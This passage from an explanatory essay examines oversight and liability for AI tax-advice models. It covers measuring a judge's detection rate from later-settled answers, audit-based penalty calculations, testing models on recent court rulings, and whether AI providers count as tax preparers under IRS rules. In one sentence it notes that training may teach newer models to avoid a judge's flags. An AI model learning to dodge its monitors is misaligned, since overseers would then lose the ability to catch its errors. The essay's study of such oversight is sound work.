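Late results can still help developers measure their judges. Suppose a developer keeps 1,000 answers with the judge's verdicts, and 200 eventually turn out to be wrong. If the judge flagged 90 of those and 40 of the 800 right answers, then *d* is 45% and *f* is 5%. With audits of 1% and the same *D* of 0.3, the required penalty is 75, not 43. The estimate is useful only if the developer still uses a similar judge, and it may be too optimistic if training has taught newer models to avoid that judge's flags.

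Settled cases also make good test questions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing models on research problems whose solutions were published after the models' training cutoff. The developer of a tax model could do the same with recent court rulings, provided the model can't find them by searching the web. The answer would have been open to dispute when the client asked, but is now settled for that case. The provider could also use the logs to find past users who got the same wrong advice and tell them while they can still amend their returns.

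The IRS audits too few returns to supply many of these results. For most tax questions, a developer could get an answer sooner by paying an expert, so waiting makes sense mainly for questions that only a court can settle.

Bowkis and colleagues worry more about safety research, where a correction might come only after someone has deployed a dangerous system. Tax mistakes are usually reversible, so tax is a safer place to try out oversight methods but an imperfect model of the cases that worry them most.

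### Who pays for a wrong answer

Penalizing a retired model achieves nothing, but the company that made it still exists, so a penalty on the company might work. US law doesn't clearly provide for such a penalty. The Treasury regulation in Tax Notes' *Sec. 301.7701-15 Tax return preparer* defines a preparer as any person who prepares "all or a substantial portion" of a return for compensation. A model isn't legally a person, and it is unclear whether its provider counts as a preparer.

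The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 85-187* (1985) suggests that some AI providers could count as tax preparers. It treated a firm that ran a computerized service for tax practitioners as a preparer because the firm's program went beyond "mere mechanical assistance." An earlier version of the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 301.7701–15 Income tax return preparer* also covered anyone whose advice left so little to decide that completing the return was largely clerical. Under these tests, a paid service that asks questions and fills in the whole return looks much like a preparer. A free chatbot that explains the exclusive-use rule does not, partly because nobody pays for it. A general subscription that people also use for taxes falls in between, and the IRS doesn't seem to have settled how the definition applies to chatbots.

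Even if a provider counted as a preparer, the penalty might be small. Suppose a model makes the same unreasonable claim on 100,000 returns. At an audit rate of 0.3%, the IRS would examine 300 of them. If it found the error every time and charged the $1,000 minimum, the provider would pay $300,000, or $3 for each wrong return. A large company could at least pay the penalty, unlike many storefront preparers.

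For now, users bear most of the cost. Like preparers' clients, they remain responsible for their returns, as the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024) notes in its advice on AI. The IRS's *Dirty Dozen tax scams for 2026* (2026) advises users not to rely on AI for complex questions. The penalty for negligence is 20% of the underpayment, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Tax Court Penalizes ‘Pretty Sophisticated’ Taxpayer*. If the tuner underpaid by $150 because a chatbot counted the whole bedroom, the penalty would be $30.

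Whether a taxpayer is penalized for following bad advice may depend on whether it came from a person. Taxpayers can escape a penalty by showing reasonable cause, which can include relying on a qualified adviser. In a case described by the blog Federal Tax Procedure (2026), the Tax Court found that a family had reasonable cause because they relied on a large advisory firm. Software gives much less protection. *Reliance on tax software does not let taxpayer off the hook* (Smalley, 2017) reports a Tax Court decision that a taxpayer couldn't blame a program for errors that led to penalties. The tax lawyer Wood (2026) makes the same point about AI in the title of an article, *IRS Waives Penalties For Reasonable Cause—Not For AI Tax Research*. The law firm Gray Reed (2025) notes that the court has declined to say a software malfunction can never be an excuse, and that nobody yet knows whether relying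 on an accountant who used AI would count as reasonable cause.

A provider can also accept some of the risk by contract. Shaw's *Do Not 'Solely Rely' on AI Tax Advice, Says Taxpayer Advocate* reports that H&R Block said in 2024 that its AI assistant came with the company's guarantees of accuracy, audit support and the maximum refund. The accuracy guarantee gives the company a reason to find errors that would cost it money. But the company pays only when someone discovers a mistake, so at current audit rates it would rarely pay for an inflated refund, while customers who suspect they missed a deduction can complain at once.
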